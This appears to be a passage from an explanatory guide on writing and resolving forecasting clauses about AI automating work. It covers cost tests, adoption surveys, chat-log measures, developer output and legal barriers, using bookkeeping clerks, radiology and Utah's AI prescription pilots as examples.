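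The figures are from January 2024 and are best read as historical. The engineering costs came from a single project that did not involve images, although cutting them to a fifth would have raised the 23% to no more than 33%. The larger problem with applying the result to current AI is that Svanberg and colleagues assumed developers would have to adapt a system to each task, and they expected language models to carry over between settings more easily. A bookkeeping firm in 2026 can rent a general model whose developer has spread the cost of building it over a vast number of customers. But the firm still has to connect the model to its own records, so the formula still needs its integration term.

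Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, a summary by some of the same researchers, concludes that automation is likely to come in two phases. Firms would first automate the tasks that are already worth automating, then progress would slow because the rest would require much cheaper systems or new ways of sharing them. On this view, AI could meet a low threshold, such as doing a fifth of the work at human cost, long before a high one, even if it could do all the work from the start.

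### When automating part of a task is cheaper

A cost test that treats each task as all or nothing can miss cases where firms would split a task between AI and a person. Suppose a clerk costs $25 for a task that AI alone could do reliably for $30. If AI could do 80% of the task for $6 and the clerk could finish it for $5, the firm would pay $11 in total. AI would fail the test because it costs more than the clerk for the whole task, even though the firm would use it for most of the task and spend less than half as much.

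Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, extended the work on computer vision to allow for this. They argue that each further improvement in accuracy takes more data and computing than the last, so the final few percentage points can cost far more than everything before them. A firm therefore improves its system until the next gain would cost more than the labour it saves. If the system is still not accurate enough to work alone, people do the remaining work. For example, a radiology system might narrow the possible diagnoses to a few likely ones and leave the choice to a doctor.

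How much of a task is worth automating varies. In their estimates, AI could take over almost all of the visual work of airport security screeners, which involves telling a few kinds of object apart. Zoologists who classify animals choose among about 260 categories. AI could save them some time at a reasonable cost, but fully automating this task would be too expensive.

Li and colleagues find that when each firm has its own system, automation is worthwhile for only 10.8% of the pay for visual work (8.4% through partial automation and 2.4% through full automation). If the whole economy shares one system for each task, the total is 99.6%, and full automation accounts for 95.8%. This study uses a different cost model from the one behind the earlier 23% figure and counts only the visual part of each task, so the drop to 10.8% does not mean that AI became less economical.

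Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their figures support this only for firms that build separate systems. When firms share a system, the cost of those last few percentage points is spread so widely that full automation is almost always cheaper. Which result applies to bookkeeping depends on whether one product can serve most firms or each firm's accounts require expensive adjustments.

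Partial automation is another reason for the bookkeeping clause to count hours instead of completed tasks. AI could do 60% of the work in each of a clerk's tasks without completing any of them.

### One copy or enough copies

A low cost per task in a trial does not guarantee that AI could do the work of a whole occupation at that cost. In an Open Philanthropy report, Davidson therefore counts AI as able to perform a task if a single copy can do it, but as able to automate the task only if there are enough copies to replace everyone who does it.

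Suppose the computers available for bookkeeping could do the work of 15,000 clerks, or 1% of the 1.5 million in the United States. One copy of the AI is enough to show that it can do bookkeeping as well as a clerk. But if the clause means that AI could take over half of the country's bookkeeping, that would take 50 times as many computers.

This distinction makes little difference in Davidson's model. Requiring enough copies of the AI usually changes the time it takes to go from a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them by less than a year, because computing power for running AI is rarely the bottleneck. This result depends on the model's assumptions about chips and software, so someone who expects much slower growth in chip production should expect a longer gap.

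### Today's prices and prices at full use

Even if there were enough computers, automating half the country's bookkeeping could change the prices used in the cost test. The first firm to adopt AI barely affects the price of computing or clerks' wages. If every firm adopted it, they would compete for the same chips, and hundreds of thousands of clerks would compete for the remaining jobs.

In the earlier example, the system costs $17.75 and a clerk costs $25. Suppose mass adoption quadruples the price of computing, raising the cost of an attempt from $2 to $8. The system then costs $25.25, slightly more than the clerk. If wages also fall by a fifth, cheaper checking brings the system's cost down to $24, but the clerk's falls to $20. A system that passes the test at today's prices can therefore fail it at the prices that mass adoption would create.

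| | Cost with AI | Cost with a clerk | AI no dearer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's prices | $17.75 | $25.00 | Yes |
| Computing costs four times as much | $25.25 | $25.00 | No |
| Computing costs four times as much and wages fall by a fifth | $24.00 | $20.00 | No |

As more firms switched to the system, AI would become more expensive and clerks cheaper, until the next firm had nothing to gain by switching. Adoption might stop at 30% of the work, even though AI could do all of it and was cheaper than clerks for every firm at the start.

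Widespread use could also make AI cheaper relative to human labor. High demand would encourage manufacturers to make more chips, and a vendor could spread its costs over more customers. Wages might rise if AI made the economy much richer and people were still needed for part of the work. A test at current prices requires only a trial and its invoices, but a test at full use requires a forecast of the whole market, including how long manufacturers have had to respond.

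Economic studies often use current prices even for scenarios in which AI is very widely used. Li and colleagues hold wages and computing costs fixed, including in their estimate that 99.6% of visual work would be worth automating with shared systems. This simplification is reasonable for computer vision, since they estimate that the affected work accounts for less than 4% of all US pay. It would be much less reasonable for AI that could do more than half of the world's work, measured by wages, as in Karnofsky's detailed definition, because automation on that scale would almost certainly change wages.

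The right prices to use seem to depend on the type of clause. Current prices are appropriate for a feasibility clause, because it doesn't require anyone to adopt the system. A conditional-deployment clause such as Cotra's makes sense only at the prices that would exist if people used AI everywhere it was profitable. Today's prices would overstate the effect of AI in that case, because they would include sales that firms would no longer want to make once everyone else had switched to AI.

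Ines and Tom's clause is about feasibility. They could replace "at no more than their cost" with "at a total cost per accepted task no higher than US employers' average cost for a clerk to do the same task, at December 2028 prices, including checking, errors on both sides, and integration spread over five years at a firm with 10,000 such tasks a year." They may disagree about the 10,000 figure, but they can settle that before they make their forecasts.

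### Human cost as a separate hurdle

Some forecasters consider the possibility that AI will be able to do the work but cost more than humans. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders considered this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, their 2023 entry to Open Philanthropy's contest. They took the contest's definition to mean AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and stressed that a superhuman but expensive AI would not qualify.

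"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" lists ten things that all have to happen by 2043 and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened. It gives a 60% chance that researchers will invent the necessary algorithms, but only a 16% chance, the lowest of the ten, that running the AI will then cost less than $25 for the equivalent of an hour of human work. Other steps include cheap robots, a huge expansion in chips and power, and no war or pandemic that causes too much delay. The product of all ten probabilities is 0.4%, or 2.5% without the cost step.

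The 16% rested largely on a comparison with the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that imitating the brain's useful work would take about a million arithmetic operations each time a synapse, a connection between neurons, passed on a signal. On that estimate, AI would need an enormous gain in efficiency to compete with a person on price.

One critic replied that existing AI already contradicted the estimate, which implied that matching human vision would take millions of times more computing than anyone had ever used, yet AI had matched people on many visual tasks. Another forecaster favored a much lower estimate for the brain, about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and argued that a machine that powerful would already cost about as much to run as a human worker. Sanders answered that they did not think AI had to be as inefficient as their estimate for the brain implied, and that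 AI was already far better than people at some tasks, but they expected the earliest AGI to be expensive and uneven. Sanders was open to lowering the estimate by a factor of 10 to 100, which would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16%. With the other steps unchanged, the final answer would rise to between about 0.7% and 0.9%, so this dispute alone could not overturn their conclusion.

The critic's other main objection was that the steps could compensate for one another. Efficient algorithms would reduce the number of chips needed, and very capable AI could make do with poor robots. Multiplying the steps' probabilities treats a setback in any one of them as fatal. Another commenter thought that cheap AI and a large expansion in chip production were strongly correlated. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed, but said they had already allowed for this by making each probability conditional on the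 earlier steps, and that their 46% for chips and power would otherwise have been much lower. Conditional probabilities account for correlation, but if one step can make another unnecessary, a list that requires both will still understate the chance of success.

The critic was also puzzled that the list included a step requiring more chips, since AI at under $25 an hour seemed to imply the whole conclusion. One possible explanation is that current prices differ from prices at full use. A few copies could run for $25 an hour even if the chips to run billions of them at that price did not exist. On this reading, the cost step covers only the price of running one more copy, and the step about chips and power covers whether billions could run at that price.

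A flat $25 an hour is also a poor measure of human cost. Much of the world's work pays far less, so AI could meet the $25 limit and still be more expensive than the people doing that work. AI that did the work of surgeons or lawyers for $100 an hour would exceed the limit, even though it would be cheaper than hiring them. Sanders acknowledged that the definition mattered a lot, and said they would have given higher probabilities for AI that was as smart as humans, or that more than doubled world GDP.

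Since 2023, the price of computing has looked like a smaller obstacle for work that AI can already attempt. OpenAI's claim that models are 100 times cheaper than experts leaves out human review, but it suggests that running the model is a small part of the total cost. In the research trial by Kirgis and colleagues, both agents failed with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, so a larger budget probably would not have helped. The cost of running AI that could do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, is unknown because no such AI exists. Still, this evidence suggests that forecasters who expect cost to delay AI should consider the costs of checking, errors and integration as well as the price of an attempt.

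## Measuring how much work AI actually does

Ines and Tom's clause is about what AI could do. The matching adoption clause, "AI does at least half the work that US bookkeeping clerks did in 2025", needs no trials or cost formula. But a judge still has to measure how much of the work AI does, and most published figures measure something else, such as how many firms or workers use AI.

### Six percentages from one workforce

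Suppose ten firms employ 100 bookkeeping clerks, who each work 40 hours a week and do the same ten kinds of task. Eight of the firms use AI for something, even if only to write advertisements. Forty of the clerks use it in their own work. Each of them uses it for six hours a week on four of the ten kinds of task, and together they use it on seven. One firm also has a system that matches invoices overnight with no human involved, work that would take clerks 40 hours a week.

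| What the judge counts | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI at all | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Kinds of task for which any clerk uses AI | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| Clerks who use AI | 40 of 100 | 40% |
| Tasks done with AI, counting each clerk's ten tasks separately | 160 of 1,000 | 16% |
| Hours clerks spend using AI | 240 of 4,000 | 6% |
| Work AI does with no human, in the hours clerks would need for it | 40 of 4,040 | 1% |

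In the same week, an adoption clause with a threshold of half would be true by the first two measures and false by the other four. The bookkeeping clause is about work that AI does, so the last row is the closest measure, although more work would count under a clause that allows some human help.

The hours clerks spend using AI are a poor measure of how much work it does, because they can fall as AI takes over more of the work. A clerk who spends six minutes handing over a reconciliation that used to take three hours adds only six minutes to the total. If AI then does so much that the firm lets the clerk go, even those six minutes disappear. Counting the hours clerks would have needed to do the work themselves, as in the last row, avoids this problem.

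### Counting firms, workers and hours

Surveys of AI adoption produce very different figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compared three American surveys from late 2025. In the Census Bureau's survey, about 18% of firms had adopted AI. In a survey of individuals, about 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. In a survey of executives, 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI, according to TechInformed.

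All three figures could be correct. A shop with two employees and a bank with 50,000 each count once in a tally of firms, so the firms that use AI can be a small minority and still employ most workers. Many of those workers may never use AI.

The wording of the question also matters. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services". It then began asking about use "in any of its business functions", according to the Federal Reserve (2026). A bakery that used AI only for its accounts could have answered no in October and yes in November. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes most of the gap between surveys of firms and surveys of workers to measurement differences of this kind. A forecasting question tied to the Census figure could have resolved "yes" because the survey's wording changed.

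The share of workers who count as AI users depends on how often they must use it to qualify. *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (The Common Sense, 2026) reports a Gallup poll of 23,717 employed adults from early 2026. Half used AI at work at least a few times a year, 28% at least a few times a week, and 13% every day.

The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the past week, but it assisted only 6.3% of all work hours and saved 2.2%.

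Both hours figures are rough. For the first, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) ask people whether they used AI on one workday, more than one or every one, and for roughly how long each day. Someone who ticks "1 to 4 hours" for all five days could have used it for anywhere from 5 to 20 hours. For the companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026), they ask how many more hours the same work would have taken without AI, which respondents can only guess.

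### Exposure and observed exposure

Many studies of AI and jobs begin with *exposure*, an estimate of the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. In ratings from 2023 that Anthropic uses, a task scores 1 if a language model alone could help people do it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. A high score means that AI could speed up a worker's tasks, which doesn't necessarily mean it could replace the worker.

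Anthropic's study of labour markets compares these ratings with *observed exposure*, the share of a job's tasks with evidence of AI use. A task counts if a language model could in theory speed it up and it appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. Fully automated use gets full weight, and use in which a person works with Claude gets half. Anthropic then averages the tasks in each occupation, weighted by the time workers spend on them. A job in which people used Claude to help with every task but never handed one over completely would score 50%.

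Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers, who copy information from documents into computers, score 67%. About 30% of workers are in occupations that score zero, including cooks, bartenders and lifeguards. Anthropic had never seen Claude do some of the tasks that have the full score in the 2023 ratings, such as authorising drug refills.

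A minority of heavy users can make a task count for the whole occupation, as in the second row of the bookkeeping table. The 75% figure for programmers therefore does not mean that AI does three quarters of their work or that three quarters of them use it.

In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 14,000 employed Americans to find out how many workers use AI for each task. The survey ran in four waves between August 2025 and May 2026. Each person saw the ten most important tasks in their occupation, according to O*NET, and said which ones they did and which of those they regularly did with AI's help.

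Bick and colleagues describe the use of generative AI at work as "widespread but shallow". By May 2026, 45% of workers used it for their jobs. Over a fifth of workers used it in more than 80% of occupations, but more than half did in only 40% of occupations. The share of people doing a task who used AI for it exceeded half in fewer than 3% of tasks and didn't reach 70% in any.

Exposure predicted only part of this pattern. The best of six exposure scores explained 53% of the differences in adoption between occupations, and a score from 2018 explained less than 1%. The table shows some of the largest gaps between actual adoption and what Bick and colleagues predicted from a version of the 2023 ratings.

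| Occupation | Predicted share using AI | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54% | 8% |
| Medical secretaries | 61% | 17% |
| Data entry keyers | 56% | 27% |
| Customer service representatives | 61% | 30% |
| Chief executives | 52% | 80% |
| Special education teachers | 39% | 71% |
| Construction equipment operators | 20% | 61% |

Bick and colleagues suggest that confidentiality rules and standardised procedures limit clerical workers' use of AI, while people with more freedom at work find uses that the scores didn't account for. Some of the errors may also be due to chance, because the study includes occupations with as few as 20 respondents. In a group that small, a figure of 60% could easily be wrong by 20 percentage points.

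People who do the same work differ more in their use of AI than these averages suggest. The task explains about 11% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it, and the task and the worker's identity together explain 44%. A judge therefore can't work out how much bookkeeping AI does from a list of bookkeeping tasks, because one clerk may use AI for the same tasks that another does without it.

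### What chat logs and surveys miss

The two studies seem to contradict each other about data entry keyers, whose observed exposure is 67% even though only 27% of them use AI. Customer service representatives have the second-highest observed exposure of any occupation, but only 30% of them use AI.

Part of the explanation is that Anthropic's data include work that software sends directly to Claude. If a company has Claude answer its customers' messages automatically, its remaining representatives can truthfully say that they don't use AI. A survey of workers therefore misses the work that AI has taken over completely, which matters most for a strict adoption clause.

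But chat logs also have serious faults, and Bick and colleagues think they probably give inaccurate estimates of how much each occupation uses AI. The software that sorts conversations into tasks usually has no information about the user's occupation. When an economics professor asks for help with data, the right O*NET task is researching topics in their field, but the software may assign the conversation to a general task such as analysing data, which O*NET lists under other occupations. More than 15% of the ChatGPT messages in one dataset were classified as editing documents, a task that O*NET lists only for occupations employing 2.4% of workers.

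Each company's logs also cover only its own products, and the Anthropic and OpenAI data that Bick and colleagues used left out employers' accounts. When they compared how use was divided among tasks in data from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, the highest correlation between any two companies was 0.38.

Even perfectly sorted logs would not show adoption rates. Bick and colleagues point out that the number of chats about a task depends on three things:

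**chats about a task = amount of that task in the economy × share of it done with AI × chats needed each time**

Suppose reconciling accounts makes up 1% of all work, half of it involves AI, and each reconciliation takes one chat. Answering complaints makes up 4% of work, a tenth of it involves AI, and each answer takes five chats. Complaints will then produce four times as many chats as reconciliations, although people are five times as likely to use AI for a reconciliation.

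Surveys avoid this problem but depend on what people remember and notice. A clerk may not realise that the suggestions in an email program come from generative AI, so Bick and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound. Their list of ten tasks also leaves out part of most jobs.

An employer's software records don't depend on employees' memory, but they often reveal little about how much work AI does. Microsoft's dashboard for its Copilot assistant counts someone as an active user if they have deliberately used Copilot at least once in the past 28 days. Young (2026), in *Adoption Telemetry*, argues that such dashboards cannot distinguish an employee who samples AI twice a week from one whose job AI has reorganised, and cites a monitoring company's finding that 57% of AI users spent less than 1% of their working hours in AI tools. Like any count of hours, that figure can understate how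 much work AI does, because handing over a long task can take a minute.

### Europe, and agents on GitHub

*From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) draws on face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries. Overall, 12% used generative AI in their jobs, but national figures ranged from under 3% to about 25%. Exposure strongly predicted use, especially among workers who had a degree, did more abstract work or had a say in how their workplace was run.

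Henseke also tested whether adoption had changed the tasks in people's jobs and found no clear effect. Most of the interviews took place in the first half of 2024, so this is weak evidence about the agents firms can buy now. But it does show that the number of users can rise well before anyone can detect a change in the work.

*Who Delegates to AI?* looks for stronger evidence that people have handed work over to AI. It uses about 888,000 "skill" files from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Each file contains instructions for an AI agent to do a particular kind of work, such as preparing a monthly report. The researchers used a language model to score how close in meaning each file's description was to each of nearly 18,000 O*NET tasks, then averaged the scores for each occupation.

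Computer programmers and management analysts ranked near the top, and oral surgeons and roofers near the bottom. The ranking correlated more strongly with a measure of what AI is technically capable of (0.56) than with actual use of Claude (0.26). Scores rose with pay among occupations that require a bachelor's degree or less, but fell with pay among those that require a master's degree or more, even after the researchers adjusted for what existing tools could do. The study concludes that the occupations best placed to automate their work are not the ones doing so. This may be because their tasks are hard to specify in advance, or because professionals can choose how quickly to turn their own work into instructions.

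That conclusion goes somewhat further than the data support. A programmer can publish a file that resembles a lawyer's task without any lawyer, or anyone at all, ever using it. The averaging also hides heavy use of a single agent. If every bookkeeper in the country relied on one excellent agent, its file would be one of 888,000 and would hardly affect the score for bookkeeping. The index can help compare occupations, as its designers intended, but it can't show whether AI does half the work of any of them.

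### Use is not replacement

Most firms that use AI still have people doing the work. In Census Bureau survey results published by the National Academies, 66% of firms said they used AI only to assist with tasks. Of the firms that had replaced some tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number.

Employment figures are an unreliable way to detect whether AI has replaced human work. Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among the workers with the highest observed exposure. It also found that people aged 22 to 25 had become about 14% less likely to start jobs in exposed occupations, though this result was only just statistically significant. Neither finding measures how much work AI does, because a firm might keep all its clerks and have them advise clients while AI does the books, or it might hire fewer people because business is slow.

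### More code, few more releases

An adoption clause can also go wrong by counting activity instead of output. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, using records of when each began using AI tools. It compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year could have been using AI privately.

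Developers who used every generation of AI tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code as before and made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes to code). But they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that people can install.

Suppose a developer still writes 100 lines of code a week, as before, and AI now adds another 1,630. AI then writes 94% of the code. The claim "AI writes at least 90% of this developer's code" is true, but the developer may be publishing only 30% more software.

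Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by the work that people still do, such as reviewing code and deciding when to release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. This number measures how easily more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and 0.25 is low. In a simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weights, it gives:

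**output = (½ × code<sup>−3</sup> + ½ × human effort<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>**

If code and human effort both start at 1, output is 1. Raising code by 180%, to 2.8, increases output by only 24%. Even unlimited code would increase output by at most 26% unless people reviewed more or AI took over some of the reviewing.

The gains shrank further once software reached the public. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they studied, including Apple's and Google's, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the first three months after release. The new apps may be worse, or people may need longer to find them.

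Releases are an imperfect measure of output because one release can contain far more improvements than another. The study also leaves out software that companies build for their own use, and it is observational, so developers may have adopted AI just as they were about to get busier. The researchers tried to account for this by matching developers on earlier activity and running the same test on tools without AI. Despite these limitations, the difference between 17 times as much code and 30% more releases is large enough to matter when choosing what to count.

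If AI began producing a bookkeeping report every day while clerks kept writing one a month, AI would write about 97% of the reports without taking over any of the work that clerks did in 2025.

### A checklist for an adoption clause

A judge can rule on an adoption clause much more easily if it answers these questions:

- Whose work does it cover? A survey of clerks would miss firms that have replaced all their clerks, or never hired any, so the sample should consist of firms that keep accounts.
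- Which tasks count, and how much? The clause should fix the year of the tasks and weight them by the hours people needed for them that year.
- How much human help can there be? The limit should match the one in the feasibility clause.
- Which AI counts? The answer should cover every company's products, including AI inside accounting software and systems that run without a clerk.
- When is a task finished? Drafts that the firm throws away should not count.
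- Who collects the data, and how? Software records can show what ran, and interviews can show whether anyone used the result.
- What happens if the survey changes its wording, stops, or gives a result too close to the threshold to call?
- How long does AI have to stay above the threshold? A year would rule out short pilots and seasonal peaks.

A published figure is easier to use, but the clause should then be limited to what the figure measures. For example, "At least half of employed US adults used generative AI for work in the past week" would be easy to resolve from the quarterly survey, but it could come true while AI still assisted less than a tenth of working hours.

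Ines and Tom want to know about the work itself, so they would probably have to pay for a survey. Their clause might read: "According to an independent survey of a random sample of US firms that keep accounts, AI did at least half of the work that US bookkeeping clerks did in 2025, over four consecutive quarters. Work is measured by the hours clerks needed for it in 2025, and only results that firms used count. Up to one hour of human help is allowed for every ten hours of work." The tasks, threshold and allowance for human help match those in their feasibility clause, so they can subtract one date from the other to find the deployment lag.

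## Allowing for regulation and liability

The law could account for some of the eight-year deployment lag in the bookkeeping example. A legislature might ban the software, or firms might keep their clerks because nobody knows who would be liable for the software's mistakes. These effects are clearer in medicine because the law reserves so much medical work for licensed people.

Suppose an AI system reads chest X-rays as accurately as a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in medical images. The system costs a hospital $5 per X-ray, and a radiologist costs $20. Consider three clauses:

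- Feasibility: "AI can read chest X-rays at no more than a radiologist's cost, with up to one hour of human help for every ten hours of work."
- Conditional deployment: "AI would halve the hours radiologists spend on chest X-rays if hospitals used it wherever that was profitable."
- Adoption: "AI does at least half the work of reading chest X-rays."

Without legal barriers, the first two would be true as soon as the system existed, and the third would become true once enough hospitals used it.

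### Five legal barriers

The simplest barrier is a ban. The law firm Hooper Lundy mentions measures that explicitly prohibit AI in mental health and therapeutic decisions. A licence requirement is less strict. If only a radiologist may interpret an X-ray, a hospital can't replace its radiologists, but one of them might let the AI do most of the work and sign the result. Official records would then attribute the interpretation to a human, so anyone who used them to measure automation would miss the AI's share.

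Many medical products also need a regulator's approval. *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026) describes three routes through the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). High-risk devices need full premarket approval, new kinds of device with low to moderate risk go through "de novo" review, and devices substantially equivalent to one already on the market go through the 510(k) route. By May 2024 the FDA had authorised 882 AI devices, 97% of them by the 510(k) route, according to *Global AI Governance in Healthcare* (2024). The first system to work without a radiologist may have no equivalent on the market, so its authorisation could take longer than that of later competitors.

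Waiting for approval also complicates limits on integration time, such as Davidson's one year or the nine months in Ines and Tom's clause. If approval takes two years, a system can meet these limits only if the wait doesn't count as integration time.

A law might instead allow AI readings but require a radiologist to check each one. Suppose a full reading takes five minutes and a check takes three. The hospital pays $5 for the AI and $12 for the radiologist's time, so it saves $3 per X-ray instead of $15. Radiologists' hours fall by 40%, which is not enough to satisfy the conditional-deployment clause.

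Payment rules can stop the use of AI without forbidding it. Suppose an insurer pays a hospital $30 per X-ray, but only if a radiologist reads it. A reading costs the hospital $20 from a radiologist and $5 from an AI, so the hospital makes $10 if it uses the radiologist and loses $5 if it uses the AI. The insurer could remove this barrier by paying $16 for an AI reading. The hospital would then make $11, and the insurer would save $14.

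The table shows how a judge would rule on each clause if these laws and payment rules count. If they don't, the first two clauses are true in every row.

| Barrier | Feasibility | Conditional deployment | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | False | False if illegal use counts as unprofitable | False while hospitals obey |
| Licence reserved for humans | False | False if illegal use counts as unprofitable | False, unless AI work that a radiologist signs counts |
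| Product not yet approved | False until approval, unless the wait counts as installation and fits the limit | False until approval if illegal use counts as unprofitable | False until enough hospitals use an approved product |
| Required human check | False, because checking takes more than a tenth of the time | False, because hours fall by only 40% | Depends on whether checked readings count |
| Payment only for human readings | True | False, because hospitals would lose money | Probably false |

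### What "wherever profitable" means when use is illegal

Cotra's definition of transformative AI assumes that people use the software everywhere it is profitable. This excludes the effects of slow adoption, but it may not exclude the effects of the law, because legal penalties can make a use unprofitable.

Suppose a country fines hospitals $10,000 for every AI reading its inspectors find. If they find one in 100, the expected fine is $100 per reading, more than the $15 the AI saves, but if they find one in 1,000, the expected fine is $10 and breaking the law is profitable. Under this literal interpretation, a country could bring the conditional-deployment clause closer to being true by inspecting less.

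Under a worldwide ban with heavy fines, no use of the software would be profitable, so "everywhere it was profitable" would mean nowhere, and even extremely capable software would cause no growth. It would not count as transformative until governments lifted the ban. That seems contrary to the purpose of the definition, which is meant to cover systems that nobody is selling. But Cotra's explanation was about developers who keep a system for military use, so it does not settle how to treat a ban.

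One solution is to write "wherever it would be profitable if the law treated work by AI as it treats the same work by a person." Under this wording, bans on AI and payment rules that favour humans no longer count, but hospitals still have to pay for negligent readings. Licences are harder to handle, because doctors earn them through training and examinations. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that experts including Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, think AI prescribing systems should meet standards comparable to those for doctors. A clause could likewise require the AI to pass an equivalent test.

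This wording suits a question about how much AI could change the world, but not one about next year's hospital staffing.

### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah is lifting some of these barriers one product at a time. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the state legislature created in 2024, can agree with the relevant regulator to relax a rule for one company for up to 12 months. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the main purpose is to find out whether the rule should change. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived those requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

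Utah's first pilot lets an AI from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. In a contract signed in October 2025 and published as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state's licensing division promised not to enforce certain rules, including those against unlicensed practice, when the AI renews prescriptions on an approved list. Legally, this is narrower than giving a medical licence to something that isn't human, which is what Bressman said Utah had in effect done.

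In October 2026 another company, Nolla Health, announced a pilot in which AI issues new prescriptions for acne. In *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, Lund (2026) reports that adult patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, and within about 15 minutes the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. The AI may prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, for mild to moderate acne, and it may not treat some patients, including those who are pregnant.

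Physicians do less at each stage:

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient. This stage lasts at least four weeks.
2. For up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. This stage lasts at least eight weeks.
3. After that, a physician reviews a monthly sample of at least 10% of prescriptions, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the AI has passed to a human.

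To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

Suppose a doctor would take 15 minutes to assess a patient and prescribe, and three minutes to review an AI's decision. Ines and Tom count a task as automated only if it needs at most one hour of human help for every ten hours of work. That limit allows 1.5 minutes of a doctor's time per prescription, so the three-minute review would exceed it.

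| Stage | Physicians' time per prescription | Does the AI issue it before a physician reviews it? | Within the 1.5-minute limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 minutes | No | No |
| 2 | 3 minutes | Yes | No |
| 3 | 0.3 minutes, plus any extra reviews | Yes | Probably |

A clause about how much human work remains would probably first be true at stage 3. A clause about who makes the decision is better treated as first true at stage 2, because the physician may not find a mistake at that stage until after the patient has started treatment. If automation means that no human is responsible, the task is not automated at any stage, because every prescription is issued under a named physician's licence.

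The feasibility date could be earlier than all of these. If the same software passes through all three stages unchanged, it could already do the work on the first day. The stages determine when the state allows it to work alone, and they provide evidence that it can.

That evidence is limited. If none of 100 patients suffers a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and if none of 500 does, it could be as high as about 0.6%. Agreement with physicians is also an imperfect measure of accuracy, because the physician may be wrong. In its proposal to Utah, Doctronic described a study of 500 online urgent-care visits in which its AI and the clinician gave the same top diagnosis in 81% of cases. Experts who reviewed cases where the two differed judged the AI's performance better in 36.1% of them.

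The pilot would also fail an adoption clause that required AI to stay above a threshold for a year. The first two stages take at least 12 weeks, which leaves at most 40 weeks of the initial term for stage 3. Nolla would need an extension to reach a year, and the state may grant up to two 12-month extensions. Even with an extension, AI would have automated prescribing only for one company's patients with one condition in one state.

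### How long the supervised stage can last

Doctronic's pilot shows that AI can be in official use for months without acting on its own. Utah rolled it out in January 2026. About three months later, physicians still had to authorise every renewal, according to a status report on the state's page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it planned to measure most of them in later phases.

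On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent the state a letter, signed by 11 of its 14 members, recommending that the pilot be suspended immediately. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the pilot was safe partly because the AI was not yet acting alone, since a licensed physician still reviewed every refill.

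The state also changed the conditions for ending this phase. Doctronic could originally seek approval to move on after 250 prescriptions in total, but it now needs 250 in each group of medications. With ten groups, for example, it would need 2,500. A change like this can delay deployment by months even if the AI stays the same.

### X-rays and mammograms that no radiologist reads

Some AI systems in Europe are already allowed to read medical images alone. One is ChestLink, Oxipit's chest X-ray system, which received European approval in 2022. According to its intended use, quoted in Hardian Health's *Autonomous Radiology AI*, ChestLink writes the report without a radiologist reading the image if it is confident that the X-ray shows nothing that needs action. It sends every other X-ray to a radiologist.

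In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced European clearance for a system that does the same with clearly normal mammograms. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* calls this the first clearance for AI that can close a breast-screening case, but adds that the company's main study tested a different way of using the system. The clearance is therefore better evidence of what Vara is allowed to sell than of how well its AI works alone.

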